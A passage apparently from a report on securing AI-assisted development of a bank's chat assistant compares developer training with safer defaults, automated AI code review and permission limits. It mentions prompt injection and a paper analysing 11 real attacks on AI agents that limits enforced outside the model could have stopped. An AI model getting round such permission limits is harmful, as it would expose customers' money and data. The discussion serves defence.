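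The reviewers were often AI tools. Based on the paper's counts, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI's changes and 31% of the human ones. About a quarter of people's comments on the AI's changes instructed an AI tool, for example to fix an error, compared with under 2% of their comments on other people's changes. The remaining comments ranged from detailed criticism to "thanks", so the review percentages overstate how much checking people did.

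A reviewer who carefully reads each change to the bank's assistant might still miss the main danger. If one change lets the assistant read payment references and another, a month later, lets it edit customers' addresses, the code for both could be flawless. The reviewer would see the danger of the two combined only by knowing everything the assistant can do.

### Training compared with other protections

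The experiment by Mousavi and colleagues provides good evidence for safer defaults. In the easier task, the standard Java library checked a server's certificate unless the developer replaced that check, and 41 of the 44 developers left it in place. Under the same warning about security, none of the 44 added the check on the server's name, which they had to do themselves.

An AI tool can supply a default too. In the study by Jost and colleagues, 40% of the developers without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with about 19% of those using Gemini. Almost all developers in every group left the application open to forged requests, so the tool's defaults helped with only one of these two familiar problems. For prompt injection, a useful default would be agent software that prevents a new tool from moving money or sending data until a developer expressly allows it.

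Automated checks can examine every change, which matters more as AI produces more code than people can read. But *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) found that Copilot's reviewer often overlooked serious flaws such as SQL injection and commented on style and spelling instead. Models have improved greatly since then, and newer reviewers may do much better.

Restricted permissions protect the bank even when the training, the review and the model have all failed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses 11 real attacks on agents and argues that limits enforced outside the model could have prevented them. The right limit is easier to find after an attack than before one, so this probably overstates how many attacks such limits would stop in practice. Limits can also make an agent less useful. Twelve of the 35 IBM developers described a conflict between usefulness and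 reducing risk, and one told Lee and colleagues that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the agent becomes.

That conflict is the best argument for training. Someone has to decide whether a bank's customers need to pay new people through a chat window and whether the convenience is worth the risk, and then notice when a colleague's new feature undermines that decision. Software libraries can't make these judgements. Developers already pick up some of this without a course, but habits they invent for themselves spread unevenly. Bappy and colleagues met engineers who had worked out for themselves to restrict an AI tool's permissions, and *Impossible to hide secret* (2026) found 13 such workarounds in developers' online posts.

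The software firm should therefore give thorough training to the few people who choose the assistant's tools and permissions, and expect little from a short course for everybody. If the lesson is a fixed habit, such as asking the AI to check its code for security, the firm can build the request into the coding tool so that nobody has to remember it. If the firm can afford either a two-day course for all its developers or an engineer to build the payee check, but not both, it should build the check.
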